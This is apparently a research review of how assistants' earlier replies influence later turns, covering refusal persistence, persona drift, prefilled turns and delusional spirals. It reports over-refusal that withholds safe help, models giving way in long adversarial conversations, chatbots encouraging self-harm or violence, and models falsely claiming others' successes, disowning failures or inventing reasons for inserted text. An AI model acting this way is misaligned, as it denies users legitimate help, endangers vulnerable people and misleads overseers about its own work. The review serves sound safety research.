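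Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old error didn't by itself make the next step wrong. Yet the models made mistakes at turn 100 more often when the history contained more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It resembles the failure Douglas and colleagues described, where weak moves lead a model to predict more weak moves.

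Even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse as the share of errors in their history rose. They had little trouble with the length of the conversation itself, since they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the decline is an unwanted side effect of a useful ability, since models also learn a task by continuing the pattern in the examples they are given.

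Letting the model reason in writing before each answer did fix the problem. In this mode, the Qwen3 models did just as well when every earlier total was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points to the same weakness in models of this family. There, inserting blocks of text did far more harm to a counter that the model had to read back from its own replies than to the model's work on each separate step.

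Reasoning doesn't always solve the problem, though. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, and their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. GPT-5.2 also reasoned before answering when it carried over the Jaccard setting. A likely explanation is that a model can add up numbers from the user's messages alone, but has good reason to build on its earlier work when a program or plan is half-finished. It then has to notice which parts of that work it made up.

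A user's objection can weaken the influence of an earlier answer, sometimes too much. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B a latitude quiz, and the model never changed an answer it could see unless it received advice against that answer. When it was told that another model disagreed, it switched 39% of the time with its first answer visible and 85% with the answer masked. In the masked condition, its confidence moved more than two and a half times as far as the advice justified. This pattern would be a problem for an assistant that has misjudged a user's purpose, because the assistant seldom states its suspicion and the user therefore has little chance to object.

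### Changes of character

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from the character that its developer trained into it or that a user assigned to it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one proposed explanation, which is that the opening instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. If so, the assistant's replies contribute to the drift partly by making the conversation longer, regardless of their content.

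*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift in long programming sessions. The researchers copied a real session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In a new chat, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python. Answers were scored from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like they were. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the programming session than after meaningless text of the same length.

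This is weaker evidence of self-influence than it looks. The shift was often there at the first measurement and didn't build up from reply to reply. Shuffled sessions and sessions about something else produced a similar shift. All 23 models read the same session, recorded with Anthropic's Claude Code, so many of them were continuing from replies written by another company's model. The results show that a long stretch of real work changes how a model talks about itself, but not that its own particular replies caused the change.

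*The Assistant Axis* (2026) attributes more of the influence to the user. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates the usual assistant character from other roles, such as a hermit or a ghost. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant character while they helped with code and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like talks and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only 10% of the change from the previous reply.

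The paper concludes that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. This is a good reason not to blame every change on the model's own words. But the analysis didn't include the previous reply's position as a predictor, so it doesn't measure how much that reply adds. The user's message is also partly an answer to the assistant's last reply, so an assistant that turns a conversation towards its own feelings will tend to get messages about them.

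### From facts to motives

None of these experiments measured what the model believed about the user's purpose, and they left out most of the conversations where that belief matters. Huang and colleagues filtered out chats that an automatic classifier marked as toxic, and Tannenbaum excluded self-harm and dangerous wrongdoing. The claim that models misread people's intentions because of their own earlier replies is therefore an inference from this work.

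The inference is reasonable. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies cause trouble because the model confuses the user's requirements with assumptions from its own earlier turns. This happened with the ten-inch tree. An assistant that forgot who brought up keyless opening would make the same mistake about the tenant. The cases of intent override are even more similar to the tenant's case, because the model kept its earlier idea of what the user wanted despite the user's own words. But those cases were about which task the user wanted done, and an assistant can get the task wrong without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

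An assistant may also give less weight to the user's own explanations as the conversation goes on. In one of Laban and colleagues' tasks, the user handed over documents across eight messages and the model wrote a summary with citations. In the last summary, 20% of the citations went to documents from the eighth message and 8% to those from the second or third. If assistants treat users' statements about themselves the same way, a tenant's early mention of being locked out could count for less than the assistant's latest remark about burglars.

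The inference might fail for two reasons. The model could copy the tree's diameter from an earlier reply, whereas an assistant's suspicion often shows only as a cautious tone. Developers also train models specifically on safety judgments, which may be why newer Claude models were less influenced by old replies.

Tannenbaum's closest finding to this question is that, in 14.4% of his cases, removing the conversation changed whether the model asked for clarification or refused. He counted the two together, but most of these changes probably involved clarifying questions, because the sensitive topics had been removed. The test by Chen and colleagues, in which models acted on proposals that users had ignored, is more direct, but it concerns permission rather than harmful intent.

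In a direct test, researchers would keep the user's first message fixed and change only the assistant's reply. Before the user writes again, they would ask the model how likely it is that the user means harm.

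## Why refusals and compliance tend to continue

When an assistant mistakes its own reply for evidence about the user, it bases its next reply on that mistake. The new reply also becomes part of the history, so the error can grow as the conversation goes on.

Suppose the tenant asks how door locks work, and the assistant explains but adds that it can't help anyone break into a property, though the tenant hadn't mentioned breaking in. When the tenant then asks which locks are the most secure, the history already contains a warning about burglary, so the assistant answers more vaguely and repeats the warning. After a few more rounds, the conversation reads as if the tenant were planning a burglary, even though only the assistant's replies suggest it.

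A permissive reply can have the opposite effect. If the assistant answers a doubtful question without hesitation, the next one looks more normal because it follows what looks like an ordinary, friendly exchange.

### How small errors add up

In an invented example, the probability that the user means harm starts at 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. The assistant wrongly multiplies those odds by 1.5 after each of its cautious replies, though the user writes only "okay" in between, which is no evidence of intent either way. The estimate is 7.3% after one reply, an error small enough to miss, then 10.6%, 15.1%, 21.0%, and 28.6% after five. After ten it would be 75%. By the single-step argument, it should stay at 5% throughout.

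If each permissive reply wrongly divides the odds by 1.5 instead, five of them lower the estimate from 5% to 0.7%. Either error still distorts the estimate after real evidence arrives. If the user makes a request that people who mean harm are 15 times as likely to make, the estimate should rise from 5% to 44%, but the complacent assistant's estimate reaches only 9.4%. If the suspicious assistant's user offers an explanation that harmless people are three times as likely to give, the estimate should fall from 5% to 1.7%. Instead, it falls from 28.6% to 11.8%, still more than twice the starting guess.

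The factor of 1.5 probably wouldn't stay fixed, because a more suspicious assistant writes more guarded replies, which may distort its next estimate more. The loop could also occur without any belief about the user, since a model that only continued the tone of its last reply would keep refusing too. A reader couldn't tell from a transcript which of these was happening.

Users' reactions can also reinforce a pattern of refusals. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which looks at emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, reports that refusals repeated word for word lead to an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or leaves. An angry message should count for little as evidence of harmful intent, because many harmless people would get angry after a fourth identical refusal.

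### When the user explains

In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), Zheng, Morgan and colleagues tested whether assistants recover from a wrong first impression. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and it turns out to be for a marketing course. The researchers ran 5,970 simulated conversations of four to twelve turns with each of 14 models.

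Another model wrote the user's messages, and each message after the first made one of seven moves. Three clarified the user's purpose: explaining it, asking again with it built into the question, and switching to a related question that fit it. Two challenged the assistant, by pushing back or by rephrasing the request without adding anything. In the other two, the user only stalled ("Hmm") or acknowledged the reply ("I see, okay"). Two thirds of the conversations included at least one clarification.

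For each request, the researchers wrote a checklist of about 18 pieces of safe information that would serve the user's real purpose, and a judge model marked which ones the replies supplied. A second judge rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful. Each conversation got the score of its worst reply. The table shows, for five of the models, how much of the checklist they covered and how far the harmfulness score rose above the first reply's score when users clarified.

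| Model | First reply | Purpose stated upfront | After clarification | Without clarification | Rise in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 44.1% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 48.6% | 1.2 |

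Across all 14 models, first replies covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. When the user stated the purpose in the first message, coverage rose to between about 25% and 72%, so the models had the information and withheld it because they misread the request. After clarification, coverage was between 37.0% and 75.2%, and 13 of the 14 models did better than when the purpose was in the first message.

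That last comparison favors the longer conversations, because the score after clarification counts every item covered by any of up to six replies, while the upfront score comes from a single reply. It is therefore weak evidence that a bad start has no lasting effect. Once users began to clarify, a typical single reply covered about 32% of the checklist, compared with an average of 53% for replies to users who stated their purpose upfront. This second comparison favors the upfront replies, because a later reply needn't repeat what an earlier one said. CarryOnBench never removes the model's first reply from the history, so it can't show how much that reply limited the later ones.

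Zheng and colleagues describe three ways recovery goes wrong. In utility lock-in, the model hardly changes its reading of the request after the user clarifies it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.1, the only model that did worse after clarification than when given the purpose upfront. But the gap was only 1.3 points, and the model had more than doubled its first score, so it is a mild case at most. In unsafe recovery, the model becomes helpful but gives up too much safety. After clarification, Qwen3-Next-80B covered more of the checklist than any other model, but its harmfulness score also rose the most, four times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5's. In repetitive recovery, later replies mostly restate earlier ones. GPT-5 mini repeated itself the most and GPT-OSS-120B the least, although GPT-OSS-120B had started out as the least helpful.

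The score depended heavily on what the user did. Replies to a user who explained the purpose scored 16.4 points above the model's average. Asking again with the purpose in the question worked nearly as well, but raised harmfulness more than twice as much as explaining did. Challenging the assistant, as users might after an unfair refusal, lowered the score by 7.1 points without making the replies any safer.

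Near-empty messages did worst, about 15 points below average. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that models treat a user who pauses as more suspicious than one who argues. A simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" contains no request, so the model has little to add.

Zheng and colleagues found no lasting safety benefit from a cautious first reply. Conversations that began with a hard refusal, meaning a first reply that covered none of the checklist, recovered the most once the user clarified, and they ended with about the same harmfulness scores as the others, between 3.0 and 3.3.

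The gap may not close completely, however. In the researchers' statistical model, a first reply that scored one point higher for harmfulness was associated with a conversation score 0.56 points higher, given the same length and number of clarifications. Part of that link is built in, because a conversation's score is the score of its worst reply, which can be the first. Every user in the study also had a harmless purpose, so we can't infer from this result how well a first refusal holds up against someone who means harm.

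### Asking again from scratch

Refusals can continue even when a model's earlier replies have no influence on it. Suppose such a model refuses half of all borderline requests 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. It refuses 50% of these requests overall, but it will refuse 82% of the ones it has refused once a second time, because most of them belong to the group it nearly always refuses. The first refusal is evidence of what kind of request this is, but it doesn't cause the second.

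Repeating a refused request in a new conversation shows how consistently a model refuses it when it can't see its earlier refusal. Jordan (2026) did this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Jordan gave each model 7,664 prompts from public tests. When a model refused a prompt from outside the harmful sets, Jordan sent it four more times, each time in a new conversation. Only 1.9% to 15.0% of these repeated prompts, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers.

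These percentages leave out replies on which the two judge models disagreed, and those tend to be borderline. Under the loosest way of counting, the mixed share was 21.8% to 34.5%. Even so, most refused prompts got consistent treatment, and Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable. Earlier replies can't explain this stability because there were none. The model was reacting to the wording of the request, which came from the user even if the model misinterpreted it.

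Chance accounts for some of the rest. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, 20 times each, varying only the settings that control randomness. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different treatment across tries, such as a refusal on one and partial help on another. The share was lowest, at 5% to 12%, when the settings allowed the least randomness, and some of that came from inconsistent judging.

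Most of the instability was in unclear cases. In a closer look at one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. So a user who rewords a borderline request and gets an answer may credit the new wording, when the old wording might have worked on a second try.

Refusals also don't seem to spread to every later reply. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) followed an 86-turn session in which a model kept refusing to discuss its provider and policies but handled other subjects normally. This is only one conversation with one model, but it is consistent with refusals depending on the topic.

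### With the refusal still in view

Jordan's main experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of an earlier refusal. It used 60 questions that each ask for one negative opinion about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about problems it has known about for years. Nine models got each question in four settings: alone, after an exaggerated version of the same question, after an exaggerated demand on an unrelated subject, and after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The models nearly always declined the exaggerated requests at least in part, and answered the factual questions.

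A refusal does not make every model more likely to refuse again. The unrelated demand made five of the nine models clearly less willing to answer, by 12 to 31 percentage points, but it made Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing, by 17 and 11 points. The differences were larger after the exaggerated version of the same question. Opus 5 went from answering 29.3% of the time to 65.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 24.7% to 1.7%.

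Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy stated in its last reply, so the effect of a refusal depends on how much it ruled out. A model that declined to rank every agency because it would be guessing can still offer one modest opinion without contradicting itself, but a model that refused to produce instructions can't consistently produce a shorter set. When Jordan repeated the test with refused prompts from public tests, most of which asked for something usable, no model became significantly more willing to comply. The explanation is attractive, but Jordan infers it from behaviour alone.

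The evidence is mixed on whether complying once makes a model more likely to comply again. After answering the harmless factual question, all nine models were less likely to give the opinion, by 18 points on average. With the prompts from public tests, answering a question first made little difference. But Opus 5 gave its opinion about 97% of the time when it had partly complied with the exaggerated demand, and 42.3% of the time when it had refused the demand outright. It probably partly complied on questions that were easier for it, so this may be another case where both replies have a common cause.

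Jordan's design also doesn't separate the effect of the user's earlier message from the effect of the model's earlier reply. Every setting with an earlier reply also had an earlier user message, and some of those messages were unreasonable. In the exaggerated demands, the user told the model to declare that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. A model that became more cautious after such a demand may have been reacting, justifiably, to the user.

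Inserted turns avoid some of this difficulty, because researchers can choose what the model appears to have said. Jordan cites a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which adding invented examples of refusal to the input made models less likely to comply with harmful requests, which is evidence of a causal effect. Jordan also cites an observational result from Singhania and colleagues (2025), in which attempts to get harmful content succeeded 6.6% of the time when the first reply was a refusal, down from 54.7%. This gap is much harder to interpret, because requests a model refuses at first are likely to be ones it would refuse later anyway.

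An old refusal can also do harm by leaving out what the user said. For *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 scenarios, such as an ethics course or a game, each with 20 prompts that are safe within the scenario but often sound unsafe outside it. The model saw the scenario only with the first prompt, and each later prompt came with up to four of the model's most recent replies. A helpful reply about the ethics course would repeat some of the scenario, but a bare refusal might repeat none of it, so the model would see the next prompt without the context that makes it safe.

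In these conversations, DeepSeek-R1 complied more than 60% of the time on average, while another model, Qwen2-VL, refused about 70% of the time. As with any trimmed history, only the old replies remain to show what the user explained, and a refusal shows little of it.

### Giving way

A user can also press an assistant to be less careful than it was at first. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion to contact a person or a service, up to ten times. After that, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

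Every conversation included a recommendation to seek outside help, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 of the user's ten refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

Nepal and colleagues think that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but they don't count repetition as a success either. While the user was refusing help, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies. The four Claude models asked in at least 90% of theirs but seldom repeated the recommendation to seek help. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support. The chatbots asked what was keeping the user from seeking help in only 2% of the replies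 that urged it.

Every chatbot received the same scripted messages, so what the user revealed can't explain the differences between chatbots. What the user revealed did affect each chatbot's behavior, as chatbots refused 1.26 more times before giving in when the user said they intended to act than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. Training seems to matter more, since the newer version gave in sooner in all five pairs of consecutive versions.

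It is less clear whether the chatbots' own replies made them persist. If each repeated recommendation made the next one more likely, most stops would come early. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna allows a rough check. It kept recommending through all ten refusals in 66% of its conversations. If its chance of stopping had been the same at every step, it would have lasted through about 8.0 refusals on average, and early stopping would have lowered that figure. The actual average was 8.17, so it shows no sign of growing more persistent through repetition, although 150 conversations are too few to rule out a small effect.

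Assistants that gave way once did not always keep doing so. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help when the user first refused it, yet it returned to the recommendation in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also stopped early, returned to it in 1.3%. An assistant can evidently respect a refusal for the moment without treating it as final. However, these conversations were scripted and run without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. Real people also explain themselves and change their minds.

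In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied much longer exchanges, in which a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful aim. Three open models gave safe first replies at least 85% of the time, but far fewer of their replies were safe by the end. Partway through, an automatic classifier began to rate more of the user's messages as safe, but the assistant's replies didn't become safer.

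This could have happened because the assistant's earlier concessions made further ones look normal. It could also have happened because the user's earlier messages still showed what the user wanted, or because a mild message such as "and then?" continued a harmful request in a form the classifier didn't recognise. Salmani and Lewis say their experiments don't isolate the cause. They tested only two harmful requests, and the same model played both the user and the assistant.

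Scripted compliance gives somewhat firmer evidence. Jordan describes a 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues in which the conversation already contained a scripted reply that complied with a smaller request. With that reply included, the share of objectionable requests that GPT-5 mini didn't refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. The effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 was much weaker, about 16 percentage points.

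### Separating the causes

On the evidence, most repeated refusals probably happen because the model reacts to the same request in the same way each time, and chance decides many of the borderline cases. In some models, refusing also makes further refusals more likely. But this can't be true of every language model if two of Jordan's nine models became more helpful after refusing something.

The case for self-reinforcement may be stronger for compliance than for refusals, because a scripted earlier reply had a large effect on GPT-5 mini. Observations from long conversations add little to that case, since a user who keeps asking for something harmful gives the assistant plenty of real evidence that it should have acted on.

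Researchers can isolate each cause with a different experiment. Repeating a request in fresh conversations shows how firmly a model refuses it based on its wording alone and how much the answer varies by chance. If researchers keep the assistant's replies fixed and change what the user says, any difference beyond chance is a response to the user. To measure self-reinforcement, they have to compare conversations that differ only in an earlier reply, running each version often enough to average out the chance variation that Larsen found.

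A simulated user who reacts to the assistant, as in CarryOnBench and the long conversations, makes the exchange more realistic. But changing one reply soon changes what the user writes, which again makes it hard to separate the effects of the assistant's replies from those of the user's messages. A fixed script avoids this problem, but the user sometimes ignores what the assistant has just said. If a reply is replaced, the model may respond to the replacement differently than it would to its own words.

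## Whether a model can tell which earlier replies it wrote

The model's own replies and any inserted in their place both carry the label "assistant", so a model can react differently to a replaced reply only if something else indicates the replacement. This matters for judging users as well as for running experiments. By the intervention argument, a reply the model wrote provides no information about the user beyond what was already in the model's context, while an inserted turn comes from outside and may provide information about whoever supplied it.

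### How other people's words get there

OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers insert assistant turns into a conversation. A developer may do this to show the format they want with a few sample answers, restore a saved conversation, or test how a model handles a situation that rarely comes up on its own.

Companies also switch models partway through conversations. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. The newer models then received earlier assistant replies that a different model had written.

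Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a switch more closely related to intent. If a safety classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content) flags certain requests to Claude Opus 5.5, the app by default reruns them on a less capable model in the same conversation. The user can switch back, and Opus 5.5 then reads the other model's replies. The classifiers also check files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can cause the switch.

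Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes how two models can write a single reply when a classifier stops the first partway through and the second continues from the unfinished text. The software marks the handoff with both models' names, but a model reading only the text would have to guess which model wrote which part.

Researchers call a conversation history on-policy if the tested model wrote the assistant turns, and off-policy if they came from elsewhere. Many call any text placed in the assistant's role a "prefill", but Anthropic uses that word only for an unfinished final message that Claude is meant to continue.

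### A trace in the model's confidence

Before it writes each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of one possible token, and Σ sums over all possible tokens. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is 0. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

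Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used entropy to look for signs that a model recognizes its own text without saying so. The median entropy of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta, was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, which is close to certainty. On ordinary web text it was 1.74 nats, about the same as for six equally likely options.

The texts in that comparison differed in format and subject as well as authorship, so the researchers ran another to better isolate authorship. Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all five sets of answers as if they were its own. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written, so the result can't come from one model writing more predictable text than the rest.

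Overall, Asvin G. and Lindsey report entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text, but the effect depends heavily on model size. The entropy gap between a model's own text and other models' text was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A gap of 0.4 nats is equivalent to having one and a half equally likely options instead of one, which is small in absolute terms but large compared with the very low entropy of a model's own replies.

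The gap comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OLMo-3 32B, an open model, is available at several stages of that training, and at the start it showed essentially no gap. After it learned to imitate sample answers, a gap appeared, but only for text in the assistant's role. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the gap to text in the user's role and text with no labels. A last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, widened it. The first two stages don't train the model on replies it writes as it learns, so it's surprising that they were enough to produce the gap.

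Part of the explanation is surprise, or how improbable the model had predicted a token to be. A model's own text contains few surprises because the model chose the words. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept a context fixed, added one token of known probability, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. Tokens that were more surprising than expected raised the entropy. They also found internal activity that tracks surprise, and when they altered that activity, the entropy changed with it.

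So entropy indicates how predictable the text was, and identifies the author only indirectly. Llama's entropy on its own text also rose when its instructions gave it a different character from the one it had when it wrote the text. A model could therefore treat some of its own replies a little like another author's, for instance after a developer changes the instructions.

### What a model says when asked

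Models can also report an insertion in words, and they seem to use a different mechanism to do it. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. A chat model usually settles on one food before it writes the first word. The researchers sometimes began Llama's reply with an opening about haggis, and told it to say at the end whether someone else had written the beginning.

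To find out what the verdict depended on, they replaced the stored calculations Llama had made while reading the user's message with those from a message asking for a description of haggis. They left the reply unchanged. Llama then stopped reporting the haggis opening as an insertion. Across five topics, the probability it gave to an insertion had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. In all eight topics tested, a swap of this kind could also make Llama report an insertion in a reply it had written freely.

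Llama apparently compares what it was set to write about with what the reply contains. It does this only when it has to give a verdict on whether it wrote the reply, since swapping its calculations just before the verdict was enough to change the answer. When the researchers swapped only the calculations related to surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models tell intended outputs from unintended ones by checking the text against their earlier intentions.

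These experiments used simple prompts and models well behind today's best. Studies that show a model a text and ask who wrote it have had mixed results. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to identify which of them had written a passage and did little better than chance. Most also scored below 90% when asked only whether a passage was their own. If each model had written a tenth of the passages, always answering no would score about 90%.

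### Noticing and resisting

A model that rejects an inserted turn may have recognised that it didn't write the turn, or may just disagree with it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They wrote 1,527 questions and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

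The researchers then inserted text arguing for one of the two options. Depending on the test, they inserted it as the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether it had written all the assistant text. To measure resistance, they checked whether its final answer departed from the inserted position.

The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the text argued against its usual preference.

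| Where the text appeared | Detected it | Detected it but followed it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never denied writing text that it had written. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, was between 55% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores are higher than its detection rates because it made no mistakes on genuine text. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, as it would be in an ordinary conversation history, Opus 4.5 detected only 9% of insertions, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 55%.

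Detection and resistance were almost unrelated across the eight models tested (a correlation of 0.08). Detection depended mainly on style, and resistance mainly on whether the model agreed with the text. In one example, the conversation included an earlier reply that Opus 4.5 had not written, expressing a preference for a manicured lawn. When asked for a final answer, the model chose a wildflower garden and invented a reason for the earlier preference, explaining that its first answer had leaned towards "what's conventionally valued".

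The difference was larger on questions about ethics and the model's own values. When inserted reasoning argued against its usual view, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the time, compared with 49% on the everyday questions, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, compared with 67%. When it objected openly, it either called the text its own mistake or complained that the question was a test or a trap. Some of those questions were loaded, so the complaint was sometimes fair, but an assistant misjudges the user when it blames their question for words that neither of them wrote.

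Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on complete earlier turns rose a lot, to around 70%, when it could reason first or had an explanation of how insertion works. Warning it in advance also improved detection, but in unaltered conversations the warning raised the rate at which it abandoned the position in its own earlier turn from 1% to 12%.

### Claiming successes and disowning failures

In longer and more realistic conversations, models often judged authorship by features that have little to do with who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues showed models records of attempts to fix real software bugs and asked each model whether the attempt was its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. Gemini said "I remember the whole thinking process" when it claimed a successful fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written.

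Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful fixes. Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the software tasks but only 52% on everyday chats. GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the software tasks and 74% on the chats. Some of the apparent skill came from hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally left in some messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as proof that it hadn't written the text, and removing them changed its answers on the chats by 24 percentage points.

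Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of inserted histories in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. But Wang and colleagues had no comparable histories of Opus 4.5 really misbehaving, so they can't tell whether it recognised the insertions or would disown any bad behaviour, including its own.

To compare models on equal terms, they also replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models tested. Given a replaced turn and an original one, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. The original turns came from public collections, so the tested models hadn't written those either. The test therefore measured whether a model can notice a change in writing style, which it can do without recognizing its own.

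The models rarely showed this ability unless asked. When the researchers told them to continue the altered conversations, fewer than 1% of the replies mentioned tampering. In the tests on longer conversations, most models also dropped to about chance when they were asked whether they had written every word, with no mention of insertion.

### What this means for judging the user

An assistant can't rely on its own judgment of which turns it wrote to decide which ones count as evidence. Suppose it detects 9% of inserted turns, as Opus 4.5 did, and wrongly flags a genuine turn in one conversation out of 500. A test with several hundred questions could easily miss an error rate that low. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an inserted turn, then 100,000 conversations produce nine correct flags and about 200 false ones. If an application switches models in half of its conversations, 98% of the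 flags are correct, but 48% of the conversations without a flag also contain an inserted turn.

An assistant can disown a turn it wrote or claim one the user wrote, and the two mistakes have different effects. Suppose the assistant told the tenant, unprompted, that burglars open many locks without a key. Models tend to disown things that went badly, and if the assistant later disowns this remark, it may attribute it to the tenant, the only other person in the conversation. The remark would then count against someone who never made it. If the assistant instead claims a turn that the user wrote, it loses evidence about the user, which might have been favorable or unfavorable.

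Even when a model correctly detects that it didn't write an earlier reply, this is weak evidence of anyone's intent. An ordinary ChatGPT user can't write messages in the assistant's role, so such a reply there most likely came from a different model used earlier in the conversation. OpenAI notes that in a developer's application, the assistant can't know whether there is a separate user at all. The developer, a tester or the person asking the question might have written the reply. Harmless people have many reasons to insert replies, so the presence of one should be about as likely with harmless intent as with harmful intent.

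The content of an earlier reply can matter more if the user wrote it. Suppose the history contains a reply in which the assistant agrees to help burgle a flat. Few harmless users would write that, but safety testers would, and a novelist might. The assistant usually doesn't have to work out which it is dealing with. If the next message asks which lock to buy, the assistant can answer, but a request for help with the burglary is reason enough to refuse, whoever wrote the earlier reply.

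## Measuring how much the user and the model each move a conversation

Knowing who wrote each turn isn't enough to tell who moved the conversation. If a tenant starts with a question about locks and ends up discussing burglary, the tenant may have steered the conversation there, the assistant may have, or each may have kept building on what the other wrote. Researchers have measured this most closely in conversations where a chatbot reinforced a user's delusions. These conversations give researchers a lot to count, because they can run to thousands of messages and both the user and the chatbot express the false beliefs.

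### Nineteen people's chat logs

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They found participants through a survey, a support organisation called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One user believed they had found a way to travel faster than light. Another began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

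After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes for behaviours such as a user treating the chatbot as a person or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled every message, with the three preceding messages as context. To check the labels, three people independently judged each of 560 messages. Gemini matched their majority verdict 77.9% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 between Gemini and that majority, and 0.61 among the people themselves.

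Gemini's mistakes were mostly false positives. In the checked sample, it found a behaviour in 299 messages, but the majority disagreed about 116 of them. It missed only eight. The reported rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

On average across the 19 people, users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages and chatbots in 29.4% of theirs. Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages, gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5%, and implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. The researchers checked every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. In the three messages after a suicidal thought, chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. After a violent thought, they encouraged violence in 33.3% of cases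 and discouraged it in 16.7%.

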